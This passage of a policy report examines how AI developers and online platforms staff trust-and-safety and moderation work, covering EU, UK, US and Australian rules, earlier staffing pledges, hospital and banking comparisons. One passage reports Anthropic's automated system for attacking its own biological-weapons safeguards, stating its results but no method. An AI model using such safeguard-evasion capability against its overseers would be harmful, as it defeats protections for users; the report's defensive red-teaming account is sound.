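| Irish | 3 |
| Maltese | 0 |
| No language needed, or language unknown | 6,908 |

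The language rows and the last row add up to about 12,550, nearly 4,000 more than the worldwide total, because many reviewers appear in more than one row. The English row also includes some engineers and product managers.

YouTube counted a reviewer under a language if that person had reviewed at least ten videos posted in it over the six months. Ten videos could take an hour, so the six people listed for Slovak may have spent nearly all their time on other languages. They may not all know Slovak either, since reviewers sometimes use translation tools. Even if all six worked only on Slovak, they would be just enough to keep one person on duty day and night. The template's B2 rule should make later reports more accurate about which languages reviewers know, but a reviewer who speaks Slovak may still spend the whole week on Czech videos.

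### Moderators by language across platforms

Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez compared seven companies using the first DSA reports, from 2023. They counted a language as covered if the company had at least one moderator for it.

| Company | Languages covered, out of 22 | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 22 | 41.9 |
| YouTube | 22 | 4.2 |
| Meta | 21 | 4.8 |
| Snapchat | 10 | 17.5 |
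| Pinterest | 9 | 1.0 |
| X | 7 | 11.8 |
| LinkedIn | 7 | 3.3 |

X had more than twice as many moderators per user as YouTube but covered a third as many languages. Most of X's moderators worked in English, so a high overall ratio would have been little help to a user reporting a threat in Greek. The best argument for publishing figures by language is that X's overall ratio alone would have made it look better staffed than YouTube.

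The study's ratios are much less reliable than its language counts. Some of its statistics are wrong, and the average it gives for the seven companies, 10.3 moderators per million users, doesn't match its table, which gives 12. The ratios for English are also misleading because English-speaking moderators handle posts from all over the world, while few EU users have English as their main language. Snapchat's reported 587 English moderators per million users probably reflect this mismatch more than extra attention to Irish users.

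Even the count for X is uncertain. The European Commission found that X covered 11 EU languages in its first report and seven in its second. The researchers may have used the later report or missed languages with only one moderator.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in law

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to enter either of the DSA's top classes. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were the only search engines already in its class. PPC Land (2026) explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it answers users' prompts partly by searching the web.

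The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day, which shows how much the choice of class matters for staffing disclosure.

| Service | Monthly EU users declared | Class | Must publish moderator numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | Search engine | No |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | Platform | Yes |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | Platform | Yes |

Reddit and Roblox must report how many of their moderators speak Polish or Danish. OpenAI does not have to, even though ChatGPT has more declared users than Reddit and Roblox combined, and its figure counts only people who use its search function.

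The new duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's first report under them should follow within two months and will have to include user numbers for each EU country. OpenAI will also have to assess the risks of its service and pay for an independent audit every year.

The designation might eventually cover more of ChatGPT than its web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use the chat function, which doesn't always search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That would widen the risk assessment but would not require OpenAI to publish moderator numbers.

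That would require the Commission to designate part of ChatGPT as a platform. The most likely candidate is OpenAI's catalogue of GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and offer to others. The catalogue resembles an app store, and OpenAI already includes it in its DSA reports. But it would need 45 million monthly EU users of its own. The people who review GPTs are also only a small part of the workforce that deals with misuse.

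Google, Meta and X, xAI's sister company, already publish moderator counts for their large platforms. Those counts are of little use for assessing moderation of Gemini, Meta AI or Grok, except where chatbot output appears as a public post. A Grok image shared on X creates work for X's moderators, but the same image may not if someone makes it in the Grok app and sends it to a classmate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported for 2025

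Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to disclose moderator numbers for 2025. Under the template's instructions, companies leave a row blank if it doesn't apply to them and enter zero only if it applies and the answer is zero. A blank moderator row in either company's data would therefore not show how many moderators it had, if any.

Both companies also published a written introduction to their data. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes the law as requiring information on "human moderation resources" but gives no headcount. It reports only that OpenAI uses automated tools along with "human intervention" and "human oversight". OpenAI's report from the previous year gave slightly more detail. It said that internal experts regularly checked the work of the people who reviewed violations and gave further training to those who kept making the same mistakes.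 It also mentioned investigators who searched particular services for particular harms, such as fraud.

Anthropic's disclosure covers May to December 2025 and describes its classifiers in more detail than its staff. The people it mentions review Claude's answers during training and wouldn't normally count as moderators. An outside search provider also blocks some illegal web pages at Anthropic's direction. If people at that provider check the pages, they do safety work for Claude's users but aren't on Anthropic's payroll.

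These reports meet a modest legal standard. Each company could disclose more, since the Commission encourages services to publish more than the template requires. They could use the template's rows for platforms, but would have to add roles that social networks rarely have, such as chemical weapons expert.

### EU duties to provide adequate resources

The DSA's broader duties on resources do apply to search engines, and so will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Article 41 requires a company's top management to ensure that "adequate resources" go to managing the risks the company has identified. Article 35 lists changes to "dedicated resources for content moderation" among the measures a company may take to reduce those risks. OpenAI could therefore face questions about whether its team is too small, even though it doesn't have to publish the team's size.

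Article 41 also requires the company to set up a compliance function, independent of its operations, with "sufficient authority, stature and resources". The head of compliance reports directly to top management, can warn management about risks, and can't be removed without management's approval. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by comparison, OpenAI's investigators reported to the chief strategy officer. The DSA's protections wouldn't have covered those investigators, because compliance officers check whether the company follows the law and don't decide individual cases. But a compliance head could tell the board that executives kept overruling investigators.

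Two other articles require human work without mentioning staff numbers. Under Article 20, platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and may not leave them to software alone. However, one person supervising thousands of software decisions a day might satisfy this requirement.

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service, one that stores information for its users, to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. "Suspicion" appears to be a lower threshold than the "imminent and credible" risk OpenAI looks for. It is uncertain whether Article 18 covers private chats. If it does, a company in Europe may need more reviewers and make more referrals than one that follows OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic considers only some parts of Claude.ai to fall under the DSA.

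The EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance with these rules by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under Measure 8.2 of the code's safety and security chapter, a company's management oversees whether the people responsible for severe risks have resources appropriate to those risks, including staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in another way.

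Including computing power is sensible because software now does much of the checking. A developer that replaced ten reviewers with a better classifier could still meet the measure. However, the code concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. A company could therefore give its biological weapons team all the resources it requested and leave fraud to one overworked analyst without breaching Measure 8.2.

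### Britain's rule and the Seoul promise

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has a code on illegal content under the Online Safety Act. It recommends that a service set targets for how quickly and accurately it moderates, then give its moderation team enough resources to meet them. When allocating those resources, the service should consider surges in workload caused by outside events and the languages its British users speak. The recommendation applies to services with more than 7 million monthly users in Britain and to smaller ones with a significant risk of several kinds of illegal content.

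Suppose Larkfield sets a target of reviewing 90% of flagged threats within an hour. If it reviews only 60% in that time, Ofcom can ask whether the cause is too few reviewers, poor software or a badly arranged night shift. Larkfield may fix the problem by hiring reviewers, improving the software or rearranging the shift. But Larkfield chooses its own targets, and the same team would easily meet a target of three days. A regulator would need to examine the target before relying on the result.

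In November 2024 Ofcom said that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share the chatbot's output with others. A private chatbot with no web search could fall largely outside it. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

A weaker provision appears in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to meeting their other commitments, which concern severe risks from their most capable models. The text doesn't define "sufficient" or appoint anyone to check compliance. For most of the following year, xAI had a safety team of two or three people. Outsiders could say this broke the promise and xAI could say the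 team was sufficient, but no court or regulator was responsible for deciding who was right.

### State laws in the United States

Neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI sets a minimum for safety staff or budget. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.

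A company can turn a staffing promise into a legal duty by including it in its framework. If Larkfield's framework said that two qualified chemists would examine every serious chemical weapons case, California could enforce that commitment. The law also gives Larkfield a reason to promise as little as possible, since a vague framework is harder to violate. If Larkfield later wanted to drop the second chemist, it could change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

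SB 53 also does not cover most of a trust and safety team's work. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even an attack as severe as the one in Tumbler Ridge would fall below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. A company whose staff work only on weekdays could meet the Californian deadline, but would find New York's harder to meet if it discovered an incident on the Friday evening of a holiday weekend. The 72-hour deadline may therefore affect staffing more than the law's governance requirements do.

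### Regulators that can ask for the numbers

The European Commission can ask OpenAI for ChatGPT's moderator numbers, though OpenAI doesn't have to publish them. Article 67 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the Commission demand information from very large platforms and search engines about a suspected breach, and Article 40 gives it access to the data it needs to check compliance. The Commission can also inspect a company's offices and question its staff. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover.

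The Commission has already used this power to ask about staffing. In May 2024 it questioned X after the company's second DSA report showed nearly 20% fewer moderators than its first and a drop from 11 EU languages to seven. There will be no such public count for ChatGPT, so a similar cut could go unnoticed unless an auditor or employee raised it.

Outside researchers have more limited access. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks in the EU and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. A researcher could argue that the number of Romanian-speaking reviewers is relevant. OpenAI might reply that the figure is confidential, and regulators would then have to decide.

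Australia's Online Safety Act lets the eSafety Commissioner send a company a legal notice with detailed questions about how it meets the government's basic safety expectations, so the regulator doesn't have to depend on companies' public reports. Companies face no penalty for failing to meet the expectations, but they do for refusing to answer a notice. X provided figures on its staff cuts in response to such a notice.

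In October 2025 the Commissioner sent notices to four companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. The companies were Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and the makers of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. They had to explain how they protected children from harms such as sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of self-harm. None of them is a frontier developer as the term is used here, but the notices show that the Commissioner's power covers chatbots, including private conversations that the public cannot see or report.

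A notice can be much more precise than a standing disclosure rule. The Commissioner could ask OpenAI how many people were on duty on Saturday nights in November, or how many referrals executives had refused. Those who write a fixed template can't anticipate questions like these. But a regulator asks only some companies, at times it chooses, so outsiders can rarely track the answers from year to year.

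### Who checks and what counts as a breach

| Rule | Who is covered | Who checks | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, moderator numbers | Very large online platforms | European Commission and yearly independent auditors | Missing or false figures; fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA, adequate resources | Very large platforms and search engines | The same | Resources too small for the risks; same maximum fine |
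| EU code, Measure 8.2 | Developers of the most capable models that signed | The Commission's AI Office | Breaking the AI Act duties behind the code; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ofcom's resourcing measure | Large or riskier services in Britain | Ofcom | Failing the Act's duties without an effective alternative; up to 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is higher |
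| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | Breaking one's own framework, among other things; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | State attorney general and a new state office | Similar to California's; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
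| Australian notices | Services that receive one | eSafety Commissioner | Failing to answer properly; up to A$825,000 a day |

The fines vary widely. A fine of 6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $784 million, enough to fund the 100-person team costed earlier for nearly 13 years. California's maximum fine for one violation would fund the same team for about six days. For a large developer, only the European and British fines are large enough to make understaffing clearly more expensive than hiring.

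A large maximum penalty doesn't help much if the regulator can't prove a breach. It is easy to prove that a company failed to report its number of moderators, because the row is empty. To prove that a company's resources were inadequate, the Commission would need evidence of how much work there was, how well the team did it, and whether more people or better tools would have made a difference, and the company holds nearly all of that evidence.

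Cases also take a long time. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated Temu, an online marketplace, in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risk from illegal products. At the same pace, a fine over ChatGPT would come in August 2028. By then, OpenAI could have rebuilt or replaced the relevant team several times.

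## What became of earlier staffing promises and rules

A fixed number would avoid this problem of proof. If the law required Larkfield to employ 100 people on misuse, a regulator would only have to show that it employed fewer. Technology companies have made promises of this kind since at least 2017, and governments have set staffing rules for hospitals and punished a bank whose monitoring was underfunded. Facebook and probably Google reached the numbers they promised, but those numbers were a poor measure of how well they protected users. OpenAI's promise of computing power went wrong partly because nobody had agreed how to measure it.

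### Five forms of commitment

A staffing commitment can set an absolute number of people, a ratio of people to users or cases, a share of the budget, a share of computing power, or a named post that someone must fill. In the table, Larkfield meets the exact terms of each commitment but defeats its purpose.

| Form | Larkfield's promise | How Larkfield gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute number | 100 people on misuse | Keeps 100 people while its number of users grows tenfold |
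| Ratio | One reviewer for every 300 flagged conversations a week | Raises the classifier's threshold so that it flags fewer conversations |
| Share of budget | 2% of all spending | Moves its legal bills into the safety budget |
| Share of computing power | 5% on safeguards | Keeps running a wasteful old classifier after a better one becomes available |
| Named post | A head of child safety | Appoints someone who has another full-time job and no say over launches |

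The trick with the ratio of reviewers to flagged conversations is the most worrying because it saves money and is hard to see from outside. With 3,000 flagged conversations a week, Larkfield needs ten reviewers. If it raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 1,500, it needs only five to keep the same ratio. A ratio of reviewers to users is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't account for how dangerous those users are or how much of the work software does.

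A promise to fill a post is easy to check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How much good the auditors do, however, will depend on what they are allowed to see, who reads their reports, and whether a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

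### Facebook's reviewers

In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 people within a year to the 4,500 who already reviewed posts. Reuters' *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017) describes their job as monitoring reports of inappropriate material and removing it. A commentary in Fortune (2017) called the promise somewhat hollow without more detail on how Facebook would carry it out. The site had nearly 2 billion users, so even after the hiring it would have one reviewer for every 270,000 users. Zuckerberg told investors that no number of people could look at everything.

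Facebook kept this promise. In July 2018, it reported having about 7,500 reviewers, both employees and contractors. In February 2019, it reported that more than 30,000 people worked on "safety and security", about half of them reviewers (Facebook, 2019).

The company's later announcements used the broader category. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) reports a total of 40,000 people, which a spokesman said included outside contractors who focus on moderation. *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (Reuters, 2021) gives the company's figure for five years earlier as 10,000.

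| Date | Reviewers | All "safety and security" workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not given | 10,000 |
| May 2017 | 4,500 | Not given |
| July 2018 | About 7,500 | Not given |
| February 2019 | About 15,000 | More than 30,000 |
| October 2019 | Not given | More than 35,000 |
| September 2021 | Not given | 40,000 |
| January 2024 | Not given | About 40,000 |

The 4,500 of 2017 and the 40,000 of 2021 count different people, so the ninefold difference between them doesn't measure growth. The number of reviewers roughly tripled in under two years, and the wider group grew fourfold in five years. Facebook was also gaining users and removing far more material over this time, so these increases don't show how much of the harmful material on the site it was missing.

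Days after a newspaper reported that Facebook had failed to fix harms its own researchers had identified, the company announced that it had 40,000 people working on safety, as Reuters notes. The figure did not address the report, because a company can employ that many people on safety and still reject its researchers' advice on how the product should work.

The total was also slow to reflect real changes. When Facebook sent reviewers home in 2020, its capacity to review posts about suicide fell sharply, but reviewers who couldn't review anything from home still counted toward the total. Meta (formerly Facebook) announced about 21,000 layoffs between its 2021 and 2024 statements, yet the total stayed at 40,000. The layoffs may have spared the safety teams, most of the 40,000 may have worked for vendors, or rounding may have hidden a loss of a few thousand people.

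Meta later moved toward AI moderation and fewer contractors from vendors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The 40,000 figure was so large partly because it included contractors. Meta's 2017 pledge was to hire people within a year and set no period for keeping them, and the 40,000 figure only described its staffing, so cutting contractors has not broken a promise.

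### Google's 10,000

Google made its pledge in December 2017, after advertisers had left YouTube because their ads appeared beside extremist videos and disturbing videos of children. In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, set a goal of "over 10,000" people across Google in 2018 working on content that might break its rules. That wording covers much more than reviewers at YouTube, and could arguably include an engineer improving Gmail's abuse filters.

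Press reports made the promise sound both narrower and larger than it was. Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017) reported that Google hoped to hire at least 10,000 reviewers, mostly for YouTube. But the 10,000 was a total for a broad category of workers, including those already doing the work. CNN Money (2017) pointed out that Wojcicki had not said how many people already monitored YouTube. Without a starting figure, the public couldn't tell whether the pledge was ambitious. Google would have needed 1,000 more people if it already had 9,000 in this category, but 7,000 more if it had 3,000.

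Google probably reached its goal, since YouTube later cited more than 10,000 people across Google, and then more than 20,000, but it is less clear whether it did so in 2018. In early 2019 Kristie Canegallo, the head of its trust and safety organisation, wrote only of "thousands of people" in Google's *Meet the teams keeping our corner of the internet safer*. Later figures also do not show how long the increase lasted. The 8,600 full-time equivalents that YouTube reported for early 2025 cover only one service and count working time rather than people, so they are not evidence of a fall from 10,000.

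Wojcicki also reported that since June 2017 software had flagged violent extremist material that would have taken 180,000 people, working 40 hours a week, to assess. That is 18 times the workforce she was promising. Even in 2017, then, most of YouTube's capacity to find such videos came from software, which people had trained by reviewing nearly 2 million videos by hand.

In the same post, Google also promised to publish regular reports on the complaints it received and the videos it removed. This promise proved more useful to outsiders than the staffing pledge. The reports, which began in 2018, later showed how removals and appeals changed when reviewers went home in 2020. The staffing pledge would not have revealed those changes, because Google's headcount could have stayed the same.

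### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The announcement notes that this work was separate from OpenAI's existing efforts against misuse, so the promise did not cover trust and safety.

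Less than a year later OpenAI closed the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team's share never came near 20%. The team received far less in OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets than the promise implied, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. About 25 people remained on the team when it closed, and OpenAI moved them to other jobs. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

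One of these people also told Kahn there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the work almost nothing by May 2024 and still kept its promise by July 2027.

The words "secured to date" make the promise smaller still. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work over the next four years, and chips it obtained later did another 900. The promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the total. Many people who remember the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's computing power" are thinking of 20% of the total, which would be 200 units.

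The wording then changed as other people repeated it.

| When | Who | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Computing power secured by that date | Alignment of superintelligence |
| Summer 2024 | US senators | OpenAI's "computing resources" | Research on AI safety |
| August 2024 | Sam Altman | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the whole company |

The second row comes from a U.S. Senate letter (2024) asking whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment, and the third from a post by Altman that NDTV reproduces. OpenAI replied to the senators that it was upholding the promise and had always meant it to cover more than one team. The original announcement gives this some support, since it expected "many teams to contribute", but the work it expected them to contribute to was the alignment of superintelligence. "Safety efforts" could include the classifiers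 that check every ChatGPT conversation, and OpenAI has disclosed that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of computing power in some product launches. If those checks count, the company might meet most of the 20% commitment without doing any alignment research.

Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that the team didn't get what it expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its literal promise, since the four years had barely begun. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough standing at the company to win arguments over chips, and he stopped working there after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. One source disagreed about the timing and traced the shortage to the team's earliest days. Either way, the public promise gave the team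 little authority with executives who wanted the same chips for something else.

### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that safety research is far behind research on making models more capable, and won't catch up without comparable funding.

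Like OpenAI's pledge, this proposal concerns research more than the daily work against misuse. Suppose Larkfield spends $3 billion a year on research. A third would be $1 billion, enough to pay 16 times over for the 100-person misuse team costed earlier. But Larkfield could spend all of it on alignment and leave that team unchanged. Reviewing accounts and answering appeals are operating costs and probably wouldn't count as research. Some of the money might still help indirectly, for example by producing a better classifier.

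Newer proposals focus on computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare two sources of extra computing power for safety: taking it from customers, who would get worse service, or from capabilities research, delaying new capabilities. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumed risk for development at full speed, and the 51% depends on it, so neither is a forecast.

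The model is more useful as a guide to designing a promise. Gan finds that, among rules that set a constant share, a company loses little by committing before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also makes models more capable. This exception may be common. A technique that helps a model follow a safety policy may also help it follow a customer's instructions, and a company could then count one project as either safety or product development. If OpenAI's pledge means that most of the computing power arrives in the fourth year, the benefit of spending early also counts against that schedule.

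*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to measure how companies use their compute. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours, type of work and user, so that auditors could check the totals before the company publishes them. The sample log includes an entry for a misuse classifier. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, which is far more ambitious than checking a safety budget. Still, OpenAI's 20% compute pledge would have been much easier to judge if such a log had existed in 2023 and the company had defined "safety" in advance.

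### Anthropic's dated roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals with target dates and keeps a public log of what became of them. The company hopes that publishing the goals will force departments with different managers to work together.

One entry records a delay that outsiders probably wouldn't have heard about otherwise. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of two ambitious security projects by 15 May 2026. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September, saying it had shifted "the relevant resources" to a broader effort to strengthen its security. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the first phase. It said it had built trial versions of highly isolated computer systems but had given less attention to the physical security to match "in favor of other work".

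Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards before its target date of 1 January 2027. It compared the system with outsiders who had competed for prizes by trying to get past the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of classifiers. It needed a day or two, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. Anthropic also retired a goal on alignment, and admitted that it had tested some of its arguments less than it had intended.

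Anthropic chooses the goals in the log, decides whether it has met them and can drop them. It also removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, although its employees, its board and the trust that elects most of the board can read the full text. The word "resources" could mean five people or fifty. Despite these weaknesses, readers can see that a date slipped, when it slipped and what the company did instead. By contrast, the public learned of the shortage under OpenAI's pledge from Leike, after he resigned, and then from the people who spoke to Kahn.

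Only one dated goal on the October list belongs to Safeguards. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants software that can investigate attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Anthropic has promised this capability without saying how many people it will take. If the software works, Anthropic could investigate more attacks with fewer investigators, which a promise to keep 50 investigators would have discouraged. If it doesn't work, readers should learn this from the January update, provided Anthropic grades itself honestly. The goal doesn't cover fraud, child safety or threats of violence, so it couldn't replace a commitment covering all misuse.

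### Nurses in Queensland

A binding ratio can work well, and the best evidence comes from hospitals. In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night, averaged across each adult medical or surgical ward. In a 2021 Lancet study, McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state that the rule didn't cover. They used the records of about 232,000 patients from before the change and 257,000 from two years after it, and surveyed nurses about how many patients they looked after.

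The study measured deaths within 30 days of admission. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with the rule. They rose by 7% in the other hospitals, which could be due to chance. Patients in the hospitals with the rule also went home sooner, and their readmissions stayed level while readmissions elsewhere rose. Where nurses had one fewer patient each, the odds of death were 7% lower.

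McHugh and colleagues estimated that the rule prevented 145 deaths. The hospitals needed the equivalent of 167 extra nurses, at a cost of about A$33 million over two years, and avoided about A$69 million in costs through shorter stays and fewer readmissions. The hospitals may not have actually saved that money, because another patient usually takes an empty bed. But even without the savings, the rule cost about A$230,000 for each death prevented, which is cheap by the standards of most health systems.

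The government chose the 27 hospitals, so this wasn't a randomised trial, and something else may have improved in them at the same time. Reliable staffing figures were available for only 36 of the 55 hospitals. The link between the rule and the deaths is still more convincing than anything available for content moderation, because the study had a comparison group and a clear outcome. Staffing also changed, with the number of hospitals with more than 4.5 patients per nurse falling from 30 to 21, mostly because of changes in the group with the rule.

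Staffing ratios are practical in nursing. A ward manager knows at the start of a shift how many patients are in the beds, and can't reduce that number by adjusting a setting. Much of the work, such as checking a patient's breathing or giving medicine, takes a fairly predictable time and requires someone at the bedside. If a nurse has eight patients, some of them will wait longer for help. Hospitals also record deaths and readmissions, so researchers can count them later even if the hospital doesn't publicize them.

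### TD Bank's flat budget

American banks have a duty to watch for money laundering. Software compares payments with patterns that suggest crime, investigators examine the resulting alerts, and the bank reports suspicious cases to the government. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to failing in this duty and to conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

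The US Department of Justice found that executives had enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to rise each year, even as profits and risks grew. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, and alerts piled up because it had too few people and too little money to deal with them. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which settled separately with the bank, also criticised its staffing.

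The worst gap was in the software. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank's automatic monitoring system did not cover 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. These included most cheques and transfers within the United States. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. If TD had only doubled its investigators, they would have cleared the backlog faster but still received no automatic alerts about the unmonitored transactions. The bank needed engineers to extend the software as well as investigators to read the extra alerts.

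Employees could see some of the laundering without software. One man brought huge amounts of cash into branches and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Staff noticed and joked about how convenient the bank was for criminals. In the terms used for Larkfield, TD lacked the capacity to find most suspicious transactions and failed to act on some that its employees had seen.

The settlements imposed outside monitors on TD for several years and required the bank to re-examine old transactions it should have reported, rather than simply ordering it to hire a stated number of investigators. A banking regulator also capped the size of TD's American business. The cap was probably the most painful part, since TD could no longer grow there while its monitoring lagged behind. Under a flat budget, growth had increased profits while making the monitoring worse.

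### Why misuse work is closer to banking

Frontier developers, like banks, use software to screen far more activity than people could, and it passes a small part of that activity to staff. The company chooses what the software covers and how suspicious something must be before a person sees it. Hospital staff can see when a patient on a ward gets worse, but a fraudster whom the classifier misses looks like any other customer. Unlike patients, criminals also study the checks and change their behaviour, so last year's staffing may not be enough for the same number of users.

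The time per case also varies far more than on a ward. An investigator might close a false alarm in a minute and spend three weeks on a spying operation. A rule of one investigator for every 100 alerts would count those as equal work. It would also reward a company for generating fewer alerts, as TD in effect did by leaving most of its transactions outside its monitoring system.

The comparison with banks has limits. A bank must establish who its customers are, while a chatbot developer may have little more than a user's email address. Software can compare the amounts, dates and recipients of payments, but a conversation about jamming a fire door needs interpretation. US law also requires banks to report suspicious transactions, whereas OpenAI mostly sets its own threshold for calling the police. These differences make misuse harder to monitor than money laundering, and make it harder for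 a regulator to prove that a developer has too few staff.

Some of the work does resemble nursing. Users decide how many appeals to send, so a company can't shrink that queue by raising a classifier's threshold, though it could do so by making the appeal form hard to find. Night cover also has a known requirement, so a minimum number of staff makes sense there, as it does on a hospital ward. A staffing ratio for appeals, however, would first require an agreed time per case. The earlier estimate for Anthropic ranged from five to 59 reviewers depending on that time. Queensland's lawmakers faced less uncertainty about how long it takes to care for a patient.

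## Is headcount a useful measure for holding AI developers to account?

Headcount can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A legal staffing ratio is the most demanding use of the figure, but most people who quote it want something more modest. A regulator may only want to know when to ask questions, and a customer may want to choose between two chatbots.

### The argument for counting staff

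In the best-known version of the argument, Olson's column compares what AI companies say about safety with their staffing. Olson argues that the technology makes errors, has had little testing in real use and has harmed some users' mental health, yet investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful. The comparison is persuasive because hiring people costs much more than making statements about safety.

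Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, criticised some makers of AI companions in March 2026 for employing "insufficient numbers" of trust and safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, recommends that xAI "build a substantial safety team". Neither specifies how many staff would be enough.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

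1. Some of the work needs human judgement, so a company with too few people will do it badly.
2. A staff number is easy to state and to check.
3. Companies cut staff before any harm shows, so a falling number gives early warning.
4. Outsiders can rarely see the harm that a team prevents, so they have to watch something else.

The premise about judgement is sound. Even eSafety, which encourages companies to detect abuse automatically, wants people to test the tools, correct their decisions and handle escalations and appeals. Developers therefore need some staff for this work, but that doesn't establish whether they need 50 or 500.

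Staff numbers are easy for companies to state. The best evidence is the 2025 notices that the regulator, eSafety, sent to four AI companion companies. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that all four could give a staff figure for 30 September, but they had much more trouble giving error rates for their detection tools. Chub AI had no error rates, and Nomi had once had them for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its monitoring methods didn't produce one. An error rate would be more useful than a headcount, but a regulator can only use the figures it can get.

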